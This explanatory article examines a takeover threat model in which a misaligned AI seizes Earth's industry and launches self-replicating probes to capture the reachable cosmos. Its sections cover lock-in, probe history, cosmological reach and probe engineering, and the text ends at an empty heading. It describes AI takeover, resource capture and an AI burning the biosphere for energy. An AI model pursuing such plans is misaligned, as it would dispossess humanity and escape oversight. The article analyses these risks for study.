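# Cosmic expansion by AI as the point of irreversible resource capture

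## The argument and the ideas it rests on

Cosmic resource capture by AI is a hypothetical outcome in which an AI that humans no longer control takes most of the matter and energy within reach of Earth, and humans never get it back. The usual means is the self-replicating probe, often called a von Neumann probe, a spacecraft that builds copies of itself and other machinery from material at its destination. A single probe that reached another star could mine the asteroids there, build a factory and send copies to more stars without further help from Earth. Nobody has built such a machine. The idea matters because almost all the resources that anyone from Earth will ever use lie outside the solar system, as the philosopher William MacAskill points out in *Better Futures* (2025), and an early settler might be able to keep them indefinitely.

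The AI in the argument is misaligned, meaning that its goals differ from those its makers, or humanity at large, would endorse. It would struggle to send out probes while people could still switch it off or take away its rockets. The argument therefore begins with an AI takeover, after which AI systems rather than humans decide what happens on Earth, and humans cannot reverse this. A takeover could leave people alive. It could also come decades or only days before any probe leaves, and the length of that gap matters a good deal.

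### The premises

Written out in steps, the argument runs like this:

1. An AI outside human control gains a large industrial capacity.
2. With that capacity, launching probes to a great many destinations is cheap and quick.
3. Nobody can recall the probes or overtake them after launch.
4. Whoever settles a star system can hold it.
5. The resources that anything from Earth can reach are finite.
6. So the launch fixes who controls those resources.

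Industrial capacity here means mines, power plants, factories and launchers, which an AI does not get merely by being intelligent. The computer scientist Ernest Davis has made roughly this point. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's notes on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), cites his objection to the assumption that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. But an AI that did get a foothold in space could gain a great deal. The sun emits about a billion times as much energy as reaches Earth. MacAskill argues that a country or company with a temporary lead could use unclaimed resources in the solar system to outgrow all its rivals without fighting any of them, and the same reasoning would apply to an AI.

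For launches to be quick and easy, each probe must use only a small share of the sender's resources and do the rest of the work at its destination. MacAskill, drawing on a 2013 study by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, thinks that minutes or hours of the sun's total energy output would probably be enough to send fast probes to every star system in the Milky Way and every reachable galaxy outside it. That is a small amount of energy only for someone who can already collect the sun's output, so the claim about launches depends heavily on the claim about industry. Speed matters because launches that took centuries would give humans or some rival that long to interfere.

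The premise about recall is stronger than the argument needs, and it may well be false. MacAskill imagines spacecraft that would carry an AI and tiny general-purpose robots, and that would build a radio telescope array on arrival to receive further instructions. Such a probe could presumably receive an instruction to stop. The argument requires only that humans cannot send an order the probes would obey, and that the AI, which perhaps could, does not want to. Whether the probes could be overtaken depends on speeds and distances rather than on anyone's wishes.

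Holding a star system requires defence to take far fewer resources than attack, even when the attacker has better technology. MacAskill thinks this is more likely than not, though he says he is not confident. By contrast, *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* warns that powerful lasers and particle beams might annihilate a civilisation in another solar system from very far away. However, an attacker who destroyed a system's occupants would still have to occupy it, and humans who had lost everything on Earth could do neither.

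The argument depends on the supply of reachable stars being finite, because otherwise latecomers could go somewhere else. It is finite because the expansion of space carries distant galaxies out of reach. In *Cosmic endowment*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017) estimates that probes from Earth could reach about 4 × 10²⁰ stars. The argument also requires the AI to want a very large share of them and to send its probes widely enough to get it. An AI that settled a thousand galaxies and then lost interest would leave nearly all the reachable stars open to others.

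The conclusion does not quite follow even if all five premises are true. They do not guarantee that the probes, or the machines that their descendants build millions of years later, will keep serving the AI that sent them. If they do not, the launch rules out human control of the resources but does not determine who will control them. The word "fixes" also carries the assumption that control was still undecided until the launch. Understanding that assumption requires a definition of lock-in.

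### Lock-in and persistent path-dependence

The most careful definition of lock-in comes from *AGI and Lock-in*, a report by Lukas Finnveden, C. Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman ("AGI" is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can). They say that a feature of the future is locked in at a given time if there is notable uncertainty about its long-run outcome before that time and significantly less afterward, so that far fewer outcomes still have a non-trivial probability. Here the feature is control over the reachable resources.

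The definition does not require anything to stay the same. MacAskill, who calls the definition the best he knows, gives the example of a contest between the United States and China to dominate the world after superintelligence is created. The winner's system of government might change beyond recognition over the following centuries, but the contest would still have narrowed the range of ways history could turn out.

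Other definitions would classify the cases differently. *What is lock-in?* collects several, including one that counts a property of the world as locked in if it will very probably hold for a very long time. Another, an earlier proposal of Riedel's, says that if an AGI singleton has stable values, those values are locked in. "Singleton" is Bostrom's term for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. If an AI takeover led to a dozen quarrelling AIs dividing the galaxies among themselves, there would be no singleton, so Riedel's proposal would not count the outcome as lock-in. Humans would still have lost everything, and the Finnveden definition correctly counts the outcome as lock-in.

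MacAskill nonetheless prefers the phrase "persistent path-dependence", because "lock-in" suggests a state from which society *cannot* escape. In many of the cases that worry him, a ruling group keeps shaping the world in the same way for as long as it exists. The group could change its mind at any time, and nobody else could prevent it from doing so, but it will not. An AI with a working radio link to its probes would be such a case. Its conquest should not be called reversible just because it could order the probes to withdraw, since it would not give that order.

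MacAskill says an effect must meet three conditions to count as persistent path-dependence. It could easily not have happened if history had gone differently, it is expected to last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifespan, and it changes what one should predict about the value of even the very distant future. He grants that there is no sharp line between persistent path-dependence and lock-in, because it isn't clear exactly how much uncertainty is "notable".

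He also makes "indefinitely" precise. Let h(t) be the chance per year, at time t, that some arrangement ends. The probability that it survives to time T is e raised to the power of minus the total of h(t) up to T. If the yearly risk is constant, however tiny, that total grows without limit and the arrangement is certain to end eventually. The same is true if the risk shrinks in proportion to 1/t, though the total grows more slowly. But if the risk is 1/t², counted from year 1 onwards, it adds up to exactly 1, and the arrangement has about a 37 per cent chance of lasting for ever. So an AI's control of the stars could be permanent in the strict sense without ever being perfectly safe, provided that the risk to it fell fast enough.

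Under the Finnveden definition, the launch can be the decisive event only if there is real uncertainty about the outcome just before it. If, purely for illustration, humans had a 60 per cent chance of controlling the reachable universe before a takeover, a 1 per cent chance between takeover and launch, and no chance afterwards, the launch would be irreversible but would remove only 1 of the 60 points. The takeover would already have removed the other 59. If the middle figure were 40 per cent, the launch would be the larger loss. The physics of probes can't settle which case is closer to the truth, because that depends on what humans could still do on Earth between takeover and launch.

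### What exactly would be permanent

Discussions of this subject often treat three claims as one: that humans lose the resources, that the AI keeps them, and that the AI's values stay fixed. Each claim needs different evidence, and humans can lose the resources even if the AI doesn't keep them and its values change.

An AI could lose the resources it took without humans regaining them. For example, its probes might settle a million galaxies, and then an alien civilisation might conquer them, or the probes' descendants might split into factions and fight until none of them answers to the original sender. The sender need not even survive. Ellery (2022), in *Self-replicating probes are imminent*, observes that a civilisation has to exist only long enough to send out such probes, because they would keep spreading through the galaxy after it died out. If that is right, an AI that broke down a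 year after launch could still have deprived humanity of the stars.

An AI that kept everything it owned behind secure borders could still change its mind. MacAskill says that even in a universe where nobody can conquer anybody, the spread of ideas could bring change without any shift in ownership. The AI might come to hold views that humans would admire, and might even give a few galaxies to any remaining humans. Those humans would depend on its generosity, because they would have no power to claim the galaxies themselves.

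The probes' values will stay fixed only if their programs are copied accurately. Ellery thinks this is achievable. A designer can store several copies of a probe's program and add redundant bits that reveal and correct errors, which would all but halt evolution over the couple of dozen generations needed to fill the galaxy. Others he cites expect mutations to accumulate until the machines fail, or to produce an ecology of predator and prey probes. If the machines failed early and everywhere, the expansion would stop and the stars would remain free, which would matter greatly to the argument. If some probes became predators, that would only change which machines held the stars.

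MacAskill points out that an AI that disempowered or killed humanity would probably go on to build a growing civilisation of its own. Our part of the cosmos would then still be occupied, but by a different civilisation. Calling the takeover a disaster for the long-term future therefore requires judging that the AI's civilisation would be worse than one under human control. MacAskill suspects that most readers will think so, and this is a natural view of a misaligned AI, but it is a value judgement that facts about probes cannot settle.

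### Where the idea came from

The argument centres on a machine that can copy itself. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out in theory how a device might do this, and the physicist Frank Tipler borrowed the idea in 1980. Universe Today's *Why Would an Alien Civilization Send Out Von Neumann Probes?* quotes his description of a "universal constructor", a machine that can make any device, including a copy of itself, if someone gives it the materials and a program. Tipler asked what would follow if such a machine were put in a rocket.

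He wanted to show that intelligent aliens do not exist. He reasoned that any species interested in interstellar communication would sooner or later build such probes, and that even with rockets like ours they would explore the galaxy in under 300 million years. Since the galaxy is far older than that and we see no probes, he concluded that nobody is out there to send them. Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probes Moving Beyond Bracewell* (2026) explains that the great advantage of these probes over the single probes proposed earlier is that each generation uses material it finds in the new system, so the home world does not have to supply it. Ellery calculates that if every probe makes two copies and also carries on itself, the number triples with each generation, and 24 generations yield about 424 billion probes, enough for the entire galaxy. He expects the whole process to take about a million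 years at a tenth of the speed of light.

Others had similar ideas before Tipler. In 1975, Michael Hart argued that the absence of aliens on Earth shows that they don't exist, though his argument didn't rely on self-replicating machines. According to the reference site daviddarling.info, Chris Boyce and Michael Arbib wrote about self-replicating probes before Tipler did. Robert Freitas published a design for such a probe in 1980, in which a fusion-powered starship would carry a 450-tonne robotic factory.

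*Physics Today* printed a short version of Tipler's case in April 1981 and readers' letters about it in March 1982. The physicists Preuss and Bolin, in *Extraterrestrial intelligence*, welcomed it as an overdue challenge to Carl Sagan's belief in a crowded galaxy. But the astronomer Frank Drake objected that Tipler had treated what is possible as inevitable. Drake argued that nobody would spend a fortune on a mission that would take 100,000 years to produce results, and that a fast mission would take about as much energy as the United States produced in a century. Jonathan Katz saw no evidence that anyone could ever build a machine that turns rocks into rockets. In his reply, Tipler (1982) divided the criticisms into technical ones and ones about the sociology of aliens. He answered Drake by describing a probe that travelled at only 30 kilometres a second and cost between 3 and 30 billion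 dollars.

Gregory Benford's letter is the most relevant here. He expected the probes to mutate, as living things do, and to compete with their makers for raw materials if the makers tried to expand into the galaxy. He concluded that a wise society would keep its probes within a few hundred parsecs of home (a parsec is about 3.3 light years), so that they would not "gobble up the galaxy" and use up what later generations would need. This is most of the argument about resource capture, except that it involves a careless civilisation rather than a misaligned AI.

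Sagan and William Newman replied to Tipler in 1983 with "The Solipsist Approach to Extraterrestrial Intelligence" (the title given in Centauri Dreams' *Science Fiction and the Probe*). They argued that an advanced civilisation would see the danger in such machines and decline to build them. Ellery finds this weak because every such civilisation would have to show the same restraint, and one imprudent species is enough to fill the galaxy.

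These old objections do not all apply equally when the sender is an AI. Drake's point about patience assumes that senders die and that their neighbours have better uses for the money, but a digital mind does not age and, after a takeover, would not need to ask anyone for funds. The restraint that Sagan and Newman expected of prudent civilisations would have to come from the AI itself. Katz's doubt about whether anyone can build the machine still applies. Benford's worry is arguably stronger, since an AI that cares about its goals has as much reason as a human society to fear that its copies will become rivals. It might therefore launch fewer probes, or wait until it could make them more reliable.

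Bostrom's *Superintelligence* uses the probes, earlier treated as evidence about aliens, to measure what is at stake for us. In a passage that *Nick Bostrom how big is the cosmic endowment* reprints, he considers how many stars a mature civilisation's probes could reach, at half the speed of light and at 99 per cent of it, before cosmic expansion puts the rest permanently out of reach. He used the term "cosmic endowment" for what we could do with all the matter and energy that might become available if we colonised space. According to *Superintelligence 8*, he also thought that a patient, careful singleton with no opponents could claim it with no more than human-level intelligence. If he is right, the main obstacle to a misaligned AI would be opposition, which a takeover would remove.

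Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* appeared in 2025, share this picture of the stakes. On the book's website, in *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, they write warmly of the alien minds that humanity might meet among the stars, and say that rushing to build superintelligence would "bring all these hopeful dreams to ruin". In an earlier post, *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares suggests that an AI might burn the biosphere for energy because the extra speed would let its probes reach a few more galaxies before those galaxies passed beyond the cosmic horizon. He gives a rough figure for the energy but admits that he has not checked it in years. The probes in that post give the AI a reason to kill people, and unlike the six-step argument, Soares's point does not depend on whether launching them makes the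 loss final.

MacAskill's 2025 essays combine the ideas that probes can travel fast, that a defender can hold a star system, and that the first allocation of star systems lasts. They also show that little of this is specific to AI. He argues that if star systems go to whoever arrives first, the groups that are most powerful during early settlement will keep that power indefinitely, and that an auction would do the same for whoever was richest at the time. His worry covers countries, companies and dictators. If a human regime with the same factories replaced the AI in the first premise, the rest of the argument would still hold, and everyone outside the regime would be dispossessed.

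## How much of the universe can be reached, and what delay costs

The expansion of space is accelerating, which limits how far anyone from Earth can ever travel. The philosopher Toby Ord calculates this limit in *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021). He assumes the standard cosmological model, ΛCDM, in which a constant energy of empty space (Λ) drives the acceleration and most matter is cold dark matter (CDM).

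### Why there is a limit

Cosmologists track the expansion with the scale factor a(t), the size of space at time t relative to its size today. It equals 1 now, and in the far future it will double about every 12 billion years. Gravity holds galaxies and clusters together, so they don't grow, but the gaps between clusters do. To compare positions across billions of years, Ord uses comoving distance, which factors out the expansion, so the comoving distance between far-apart galaxies stays nearly constant.

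Measured this way, light slows down. It always crosses one light year of actual space per year, but once space has doubled in size, that light year counts as only half a comoving one. The farthest that a signal sent now can ever get is therefore

R = ∫ c dt / a(t), summed from now to the infinite future.

Ord estimates that light leaving today could reach galaxies that are now up to 16.5 billion light years away, and he calls the region within that radius the affectable universe. The observable universe has a radius of 46.4 billion light years, so less than 5 per cent of the galaxies now visible are within reach. The limit exists because light covers less comoving distance in each period as space expands. If distances in space doubled every 12 billion years starting today, light would cover about 8.7 billion comoving light years in the first 12 billion years, half as much in the next 12 billion,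 and so on, with the total approaching but never reaching 17.3 billion. The true limit is a little lower because space is expanding faster now than it will in the long run.

About a third of the affectable universe lies more than 14.4 billion light years away, where galaxies recede faster than light. Ord points out that people commonly mistake this distance for the edge of the affectable universe. A light signal can catch some of the galaxies beyond it because the signal travels through space that is itself expanding, so its distance from Earth also comes to grow by more than a light year per year.

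Ord estimates the number of galaxies inside this region from a density of 0.0009 galaxies per cube of space a million light years on a side. This gives around 17.5 billion galaxies, which he rounds to 20 billion because the density is uncertain, with between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars. Yudkowsky's estimate of 4 × 10²⁰ stars is a little below that range, perhaps because it counts the stars that probes, rather than light, could reach.

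About 98 per cent of the matter in the universe is either dark matter, which nobody knows how to use, or plasma so thin that collecting it may be impossible. Less than 0.1 per cent of the mass of stars ever leaves as starlight, whereas matter falling into a black hole can release 5.7 per cent of its mass as energy. Feeding stars to black holes might therefore yield more than fifty times as much energy from a galaxy as capturing its starlight. The number of galaxies within reach is much better known than how much usable matter and energy each contains.

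### How speed changes the amount

No probe can travel at the speed of light, so 16.5 billion light years is an upper bound on its reach. A probe that maintains a constant fraction f of light speed covers f times the distance light does, so it can reach f³ of the affectable universe by volume. At half the speed of light, that is 12.5 per cent. At a tenth, the speed Ellery assumes for filling the Milky Way, it is 0.1 per cent, which is still some 20 million galaxies. Below about 2 per cent of light speed the rule becomes unreliable, because the probe's reach is so short that the clustering of nearby galaxies matters. The cheap probe with which Tipler answered Drake travels at 30 kilometres a second, about a twentieth of the speed needed to escape the Milky Way.

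A probe must use energy to keep up a constant speed, because the expansion of space reduces a coasting probe's momentum in proportion to 1/a. By the time space has doubled in size, a slow probe that coasts is passing galaxies at half its launch speed. It crosses less space each year, and each light year it crosses also counts for less in comoving terms. Its reach is therefore the sum over time of v/a², where v is its launch speed, while at constant speed it would be the sum of v/a. When a grows exponentially, the first sum is exactly half the second, which matches Ord's statement that coasting can reduce the distance by as much as 50 per cent. A probe launched close to light speed loses less distance, because it can lose a lot of momentum before it slows down much.

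A chain of self-replicating probes could avoid most of this loss by stopping at a galaxy, refuelling and launching again. The scale factor currently takes about 144 million years to grow by 1 per cent, and in that time a probe travelling at half the speed of light crosses about 70 million light years. Hops of a few million light years, typical of the gaps between galaxies, would therefore cause almost no loss.

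An earlier count by Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, is lower than Ord's mainly because their probes coast. MacAskill took his energy figure from the same study. They solved the equations of motion for a probe that gets a single push and then coasts, and found that it could reach 116 million galaxies at half the speed of light, 762 million at 80 per cent and 4.13 billion at 99 per cent. They also assumed a lower density because they counted only "bright" galaxies, of which there are about 0.0004 in each cube a million light years on a side, less than half of Ord's figure. The table compares their results with those from Ord's cube rule, using his unrounded 17.5 billion galaxies.

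| Launch speed | Reach at constant speed (Ord) | Reach when coasting (Armstrong and Sandberg) | Galaxies at constant speed | Galaxies when coasting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of light speed | 8.3 billion light years | 4.0 billion light years | 2.2 billion | 116 million |
| 80% | 13.2 billion | 7.6 billion | 9.0 billion | 762 million |
| 99% | 16.3 billion | 13.3 billion | 17.0 billion | 4.13 billion |

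At half the speed of light, the two counts differ by a factor of about 19. The shorter reach accounts for a factor of 8.5 and the lower density for the remaining 2.2. (Armstrong and Sandberg also used older measurements of the expansion, which put the horizon at about 15.5 billion light years. This explains a little of the difference in reach.) The density depends largely on which galaxies are counted and doesn't affect the share of the affectable universe that a probe can take, but coasting reduces that share. At half light speed, a single launch of coasting probes reaches less than 2 per cent of the affectable volume, compared with 12.5 per cent for probes that keep their speed. Going from 50 to 99 per cent of light speed multiplies the number of galaxies by 36 for coasting probes but only by 8 for probes that keep their speed. An AI that meant to launch all its probes from home in one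 burst would therefore have a strong reason to make them very fast.

### What a year of waiting costs

A signal sent a year later loses the distance it would have covered in that year. Because the scale factor is now 1, that distance is one light year, out of a reachable radius of 16.5 billion light years. The reachable volume shrinks by three times that proportion, or roughly one part in 5 billion. Ord puts the loss at about three galaxies a year, or thousands of stars every second.

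A delay of 50 million years would put only 1 per cent of the reachable universe out of reach. A delay of a billion years would put about 20 per cent out of reach, and one of 10 billion years about 80 per cent. After about 150 billion years, light could no longer cross to the nearest neighbouring group of galaxies, and travellers from Earth could reach only the 55 galaxies of the Local Group, which gravity holds together. The percentages are nearly the same for slower probes, because their reach shrinks in proportion to that of light.

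Ord concludes that a year's delay is worthwhile if it improves speed, safety or the quality of what a civilisation achieves by even one part in 5 billion. The reasoning can be reconstructed by letting P be the chance that the expansion succeeds and Q the value it yields per galaxy. The expected value is then proportional to P × Q × f³ × R³. A year's delay lowers R³ by about one part in 5 billion, so raising P or Q by the same proportion makes up for it. Speed needs only a third of that improvement because f is cubed. For a probe at half the speed of light, that means going about one centimetre per second faster. Raising the chance of success from 90 to 91 per cent would justify a delay of more than 50 million years.

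This calculation assumes that value adds up galaxy by galaxy and that no rival takes the galaxies in the meantime. With a rival, a short delay could mean losing far more than three galaxies a year.

So the expansion of the universe is not a reason for humans to hurry. Suppose an AI took over Earth and humans regained control a thousand years later, before anything had left the solar system. By then, about one in 5 million of the galaxies that were reachable at the takeover would be out of reach. But if the AI had sent spacecraft out of the solar system during those thousand years, humans might lose almost all of the rest too.

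The figures are weaker evidence of how an AI would behave. Soares suggests that an AI might burn the biosphere to reach a few more galaxies. Three galaxies are a minute share of 20 billion but vastly more than Earth, so an AI that cared equally about every galaxy and had nothing to gain by waiting would have reason to hurry. An AI with the same values would have reason to wait if another year of work would make its probes slightly more reliable.

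Claiming the reachable galaxies would be slow in any case. Ord calculates that travellers moving at a constant fraction of light speed would reach half of the galaxies they can ever reach within 30 billion years, 90 per cent within 60 billion and 99 per cent within 100 billion. Many stars will still be burning then. An owner might even prefer to wait longer before using the energy, since the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information falls with temperature and the universe is cooling. In 500 billion years, the same energy could in principle do a trillion times as much computing. Ord treats that as an upper bound and notes that Charles Bennett, Robin Hanson and Jess Riedel have questioned the benefit of waiting. If the benefit is real, an owner could gain by delaying the use of distant galaxies but would still have to claim them early.

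### If dark energy is not constant

All of these numbers are based on the assumption that dark energy, whatever drives the acceleration, keeps a constant density. Cosmologists describe dark energy by w, its pressure divided by its energy density, and w is −1 if the density is constant. According to Ord, any value between −1 and −1/3 would still leave a finite number of galaxies within reach. If w stayed above −1/3, the expansion would stop accelerating, R would be infinite, and a signal could eventually reach any galaxy. If w stayed below −1, the expansion would tear apart galaxies and finally atoms in a finite time, a "Big Rip" that would leave travellers much less time.

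Evidence that w changes has built up since 2024, much of it from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), which maps galaxies from a telescope in Arizona. DESI measures distances using a pattern in galaxy clustering whose true size cosmologists can calculate. *Probing dynamical dark energy with late-time data* (2026) summarises DESI's 2025 results. Combined with data from the cosmic microwave background, the radiation left over from the Big Bang, these results favoured a changing dark energy at 3.1σ. Adding supernovae gave between 2.8σ and 4.2σ, depending on the catalogue. The σ figure measures how surprising the data would be if w were −1, and physicists usually want 5σ before they claim a discovery.

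Newer work has weakened the signal without removing it. Lahav and Shah (2026), in *ΛCDM in a courtroom*, report that improved supernova data have lowered the stronger results from 3.8–4.2σ to 3.2–3.4σ. DESI's more recent analysis, by Adame, Aguilar and colleagues (2026), in *DESI DR2 Results IV*, gives 2.7σ with the background radiation and 3.2σ when supernovae are added. The Dark Energy Survey, a separate project, provides a partly independent check. In *Constraints on Dynamical Dark Energy from Multiple Probes*, Abbott, Adamow and colleagues (2026) found that its complete data differ from constant dark energy by 2.2σ alone and by 3.0σ when combined with DESI and the background radiation. When they left out each kind of evidence in turn, the signal never fell below 2.3σ.

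Sceptics think the signal is fragile. *An E-value Reanalysis of DESI's Dynamical Dark Energy Signal* (2026) cites one finding that removing two of DESI's galaxy samples restores agreement with a cosmological constant, and another that a statistical comparison of the models favours the constant by odds of less than two to one. Lahav and Shah cite a comparison that favours changing dark energy by about five to one. They also point out that the fits require w to have been below −1 in the past, which the simplest physical theories forbid. Their verdict on changing dark energy is "Not Proven". Supernovae observed by the Rubin Observatory may settle the matter within a few years if the current best estimates hold.

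If the signal is real, the limit probably moves outward. The fits put w at around −0.8 today and rising, so the density of dark energy is falling. Lahav and Shah extrapolate a fit of this kind and find that matter dominates again in about 6 billion years, after which the expansion keeps slowing. By Ord's criterion, the horizon at 16.5 billion light years would then disappear. A coasting probe would still lose momentum and stall at a finite comoving distance, but probes that refuelled could go on indefinitely.

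That extrapolation is shaky because its formula is a convenient fit to past expansion, with no physical theory to support using it for the future. Gialamas, Hütsi and colleagues (2025), in *Quintessence and phantoms in light of DESI 2025*, tested a more physical model and found that the data showed a 93.8 per cent preference for a future transition to a state in which empty space has negative energy. The universe might then eventually collapse, which would leave less time for travel and could bring the limit inward. But Schilling (2026), in *Dark energy could be fading*, calls a collapse a remote possibility, and Lahav and Shah say that the data do not favour the collapsing models they consider.

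An outward shift would undermine the premise that reachable resources are finite, but Ord suspects that the usable amount would stay finite anyway, since most matter may decay before travellers arrive and other civilisations would claim shares of their own. Endless space would also do little for humans who launched after a misaligned AI. The AI's probes would already be spreading in every direction, and unless human probes could overtake them, the AI would have had the chance to settle each galaxy before humans reached it.

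## What it takes to send probes to other galaxies

A probe bound for another galaxy has to reach a large fraction of the speed of light, survive the dust, stop at its destination and build copies of itself. Armstrong and Sandberg designed such a probe in the same study that supplied the figures for coasting probes. They call their method exploratory engineering, which means looking for machines that known physics allows and engineers could plausibly build one day, without predicting when. They assume that people will eventually be able to copy anything that happens in nature and automate any task they can perform, so they treat self-copying machines and AI as technologies that humans could have within the next few millennia.

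### A 30-gram payload and its brakes

Armstrong and Sandberg distinguish the replicator, which must arrive and copy itself, from the probe, which also includes the rocket and everything else that leaves the launcher. Their upper limit for the replicator's mass comes from a machine that Freitas designed in 1980. They give its mass as 500 tonnes, a little more than Ellery's figure. Freitas described every stage of replication and assumed little beyond fusion power and basic AI. His machine would take 500 years to copy itself, mostly because it gathers fuel slowly. Their lower limit comes from a theoretical molecular assembler of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ kilograms, which nobody knows how to build.

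These limits differ by a factor of 10²³, so the two authors look to living things for a better estimate. The smallest acorns weigh about a gram, and an acorn is in effect a solar-powered machine that builds a large factory for making more acorns. A replicator on an asteroid would also need limbs, tools for extracting metals from rock, and a computer, so they settle on a mass of 30 grams. Its software would add little mass, because DNA can store about 9 × 10²⁰ bits per gram.

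Most of the launch mass is there to stop the replicator. Machinery at home can power the launch, but the probe must carry its own brakes. If the brakes are a rocket, the fuel for the last part of the braking is dead weight during the first part, so the mass grows very steeply with speed. The relativistic rocket equation describes this:

Δv = c × tanh[(I/c) × ln(m₀/m₁)]

Here Δv is the speed the rocket must lose, c is the speed of light, m₀ and m₁ are the masses before and after braking, and I is the specific impulse, in effect the speed of the exhaust. If η is the fraction of the fuel's mass that turns into energy, then I/c = √(2η − η²). After allowing 5 per cent of the rocket's mass for machinery, Armstrong and Sandberg get I/c values of 0.0397 for fission, 0.0843 for fusion and 0.567 for antimatter.

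Under the equation, a fission rocket braking from half the speed of light must start with about a million times its final mass. A 30-gram replicator therefore needs a 31-tonne probe, rounded up to 35 tonnes. For the same replicator, a fusion rocket braking from 80 per cent of light speed needs just under 14 tonnes, rounded up to 15, and an antimatter rocket braking from 99 per cent needs 3.2 kilograms, rounded up to 5. A fission rocket would have to weigh more than Jupiter to stop the same 30 grams from 99 per cent of light speed.

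Some probes might not need a large rocket for braking. The expansion of space slows a coasting probe, so one aimed at a very distant galaxy could arrive moving slowly. Armstrong and Sandberg include a 1-kilogram probe of this kind, with only enough fuel for steering.

### Launchers and dust

Rockets would be just as wasteful at the start of the journey, so the design uses fixed launchers. These could be coilguns, which accelerate an object along a row of electromagnets, or lasers or particle beams that push the probe from behind. In theory a coilgun can turn nearly all its energy into motion, and Armstrong and Sandberg assume half. Unlike beams, a coilgun needs a barrel. For a probe accelerating at 100,000 times Earth's gravity, the barrel would have to be about 14 million kilometres long to reach half the speed of light, and about 40 times longer to reach 99 per cent.

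At these speeds a speck of dust can destroy a probe. Armstrong and Sandberg imagine an unshielded probe that can survive an impact of 800 kilojoules, about the energy of a grenade blast, and then repair itself. At 99 per cent of light speed, a grain of 1.5 × 10⁻¹² kilograms, about a hundredth of a millimetre across, hits that hard. The number of probes to launch for each one expected to arrive is

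R = exp(dAρ),

where d is the distance, A is the probe's cross-section and ρ is the number of dangerous grains per unit of volume. The product dAρ is the average number of fatal collisions on the trip. The chance of having none is exp(−dAρ), and R is one divided by that chance. For the longest journey at 99 per cent of light speed, with a cross-section of 1 square centimetre, the average is 3.4 fatal collisions and R is about 31. Armstrong and Sandberg round this up to 40 probes per galaxy. At 80 or 50 per cent of light speed only heavier, rarer grains are dangerous and the trips are shorter, so R falls below 2 and they send a pair.

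The claim that 40 probes guarantee an arrival is not quite right. If each probe sent to the farthest galaxies has a 1 in 31 chance of arriving, all 40 will be lost about 27 per cent of the time. At half that distance, the chance of losing all 40 is about 1 in 3,000. The dust estimate is also probably too high, because most models contain hardly any grains large enough to be dangerous.

The cross-section is harder to accept. At the density of water, a 5-kilogram antimatter probe with a cross-section of 1 square centimetre would be a rod 50 metres long, which is imaginable, but a 15-tonne fusion probe would be 150 kilometres long. Armstrong and Sandberg say that the probe could pack itself this tightly while coasting and unfold before braking. If the fusion probe were instead 10 centimetres square, the same formula and dust model would require more than 20 trillion probes per galaxy instead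 of two. A probe that wide would need a shield, such as the light disposable screen they mention, which would fly ahead and ionise whatever it hit so that a magnetic field could deflect the debris. A 15-tonne probe has some mass to spare for a shield, but their calculation does not include one.

### The energy bill

The fusion fleet needs the most energy. A 15-tonne probe at 80 per cent of light speed has a kinetic energy of 9.0 × 10²⁰ joules. Sending two probes to each of the 762 million galaxies within reach would take 1.52 × 10⁹ probes and 1.37 × 10³⁰ joules. The power would come from a Dyson swarm, a very large number of solar collectors orbiting the sun. The sun gives off 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. If the swarm turned a third of that into usable power and the launchers transferred half of the usable power to the probes, the probes would receive 6.3 × 10²⁵ watts, and powering the whole fleet's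 launch would take six hours. Armstrong and Sandberg's results for all four designs are as follows.

| Brakes | Launch speed | Mass with 30 g replicator | Number of probes | Energy with 30 g replicator | Launch time with 30 g replicator | Launch time with 500 t replicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission rocket | 50% of light speed | 35 tonnes | 2.31 × 10⁸ | 1.13 × 10²⁹ J | 30 minutes | 938 years |
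| Fusion rocket | 80% | 15 tonnes | 1.52 × 10⁹ | 1.37 × 10³⁰ J | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter rocket | 99% | 5 kg | 1.65 × 10¹¹ | 5.27 × 10²⁹ J | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |
| No main rocket | 99% | 1 kg | 1.65 × 10¹¹ | 9.05 × 10²⁸ J | 24 minutes | 754 years |

The six-hour figure is a measure of energy, not a realistic timetable. Launching 1.52 billion probes in that time would require about 70,000 launches a second, from launchers millions of kilometres long or an equally large array of beams. The antimatter figure also assumes that factories can make antimatter with little waste, but Ellery notes that physicists have made only very small quantities.

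The last column matters more for a misaligned AI, because it shows how much depends on the size of the replicator. A 500-tonne replicator is 17 million times heavier than a 30-gram one, so the launch takes 17 million times as long. Even a delay of 11,400 years would put only about one in 440,000 of the reachable galaxies out of reach, but it would give humans or a rival plenty of time to interfere. The supply of uranium is also a limit. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that the planet Mercury contains about 3 × 10¹⁵ kilograms of it. The fission fleet would weigh less than 1 per cent of that amount with 30-gram replicators, but about 45,000 times that amount with 500-tonne ones. No rocky planet near the sun has that much uranium, so the 938-year figure is not achievable.

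### Aiming at every galaxy at once

In most other models, including Tipler's and Ellery's, probes spread from star to star. Armstrong and Sandberg instead propose sending probes directly to every reachable galaxy from the start. A coasting probe needs no more energy to cross a billion light years than to cross a million. The longer trip risks more collisions, but stopping on the way would only add delay.

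One replicator would land in each galaxy, build a swarm around a star and send slower probes to all the galaxy's other stars. This takes two generations, one to reach the galaxies and one to reach the stars. A third allows for waypoints, since some galaxies lie on the far side of the Milky Way. Ellery's scheme needs 24 generations for a single galaxy. Copying errors would have far fewer chances to build up over only two or three generations.

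Probes launched directly can't travel as far, because they coast instead of stopping to refuel. An AI could recover much of the lost distance by launching again from the galaxies it had settled. It could also aim at clusters of galaxies and spread out from there, which Armstrong and Sandberg think might cut the energy needed by a factor of a hundred or a thousand. A factor of a thousand would shorten the launch of 500-tonne replicators with fusion rockets from 11,400 years to about 11.

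Once a direct launch is over, probes are on their way to every target, so there is no frontier that anyone could hold against the AI. Destroying all the machinery in the solar system would not stop any of the probes.

### Where the design could fail

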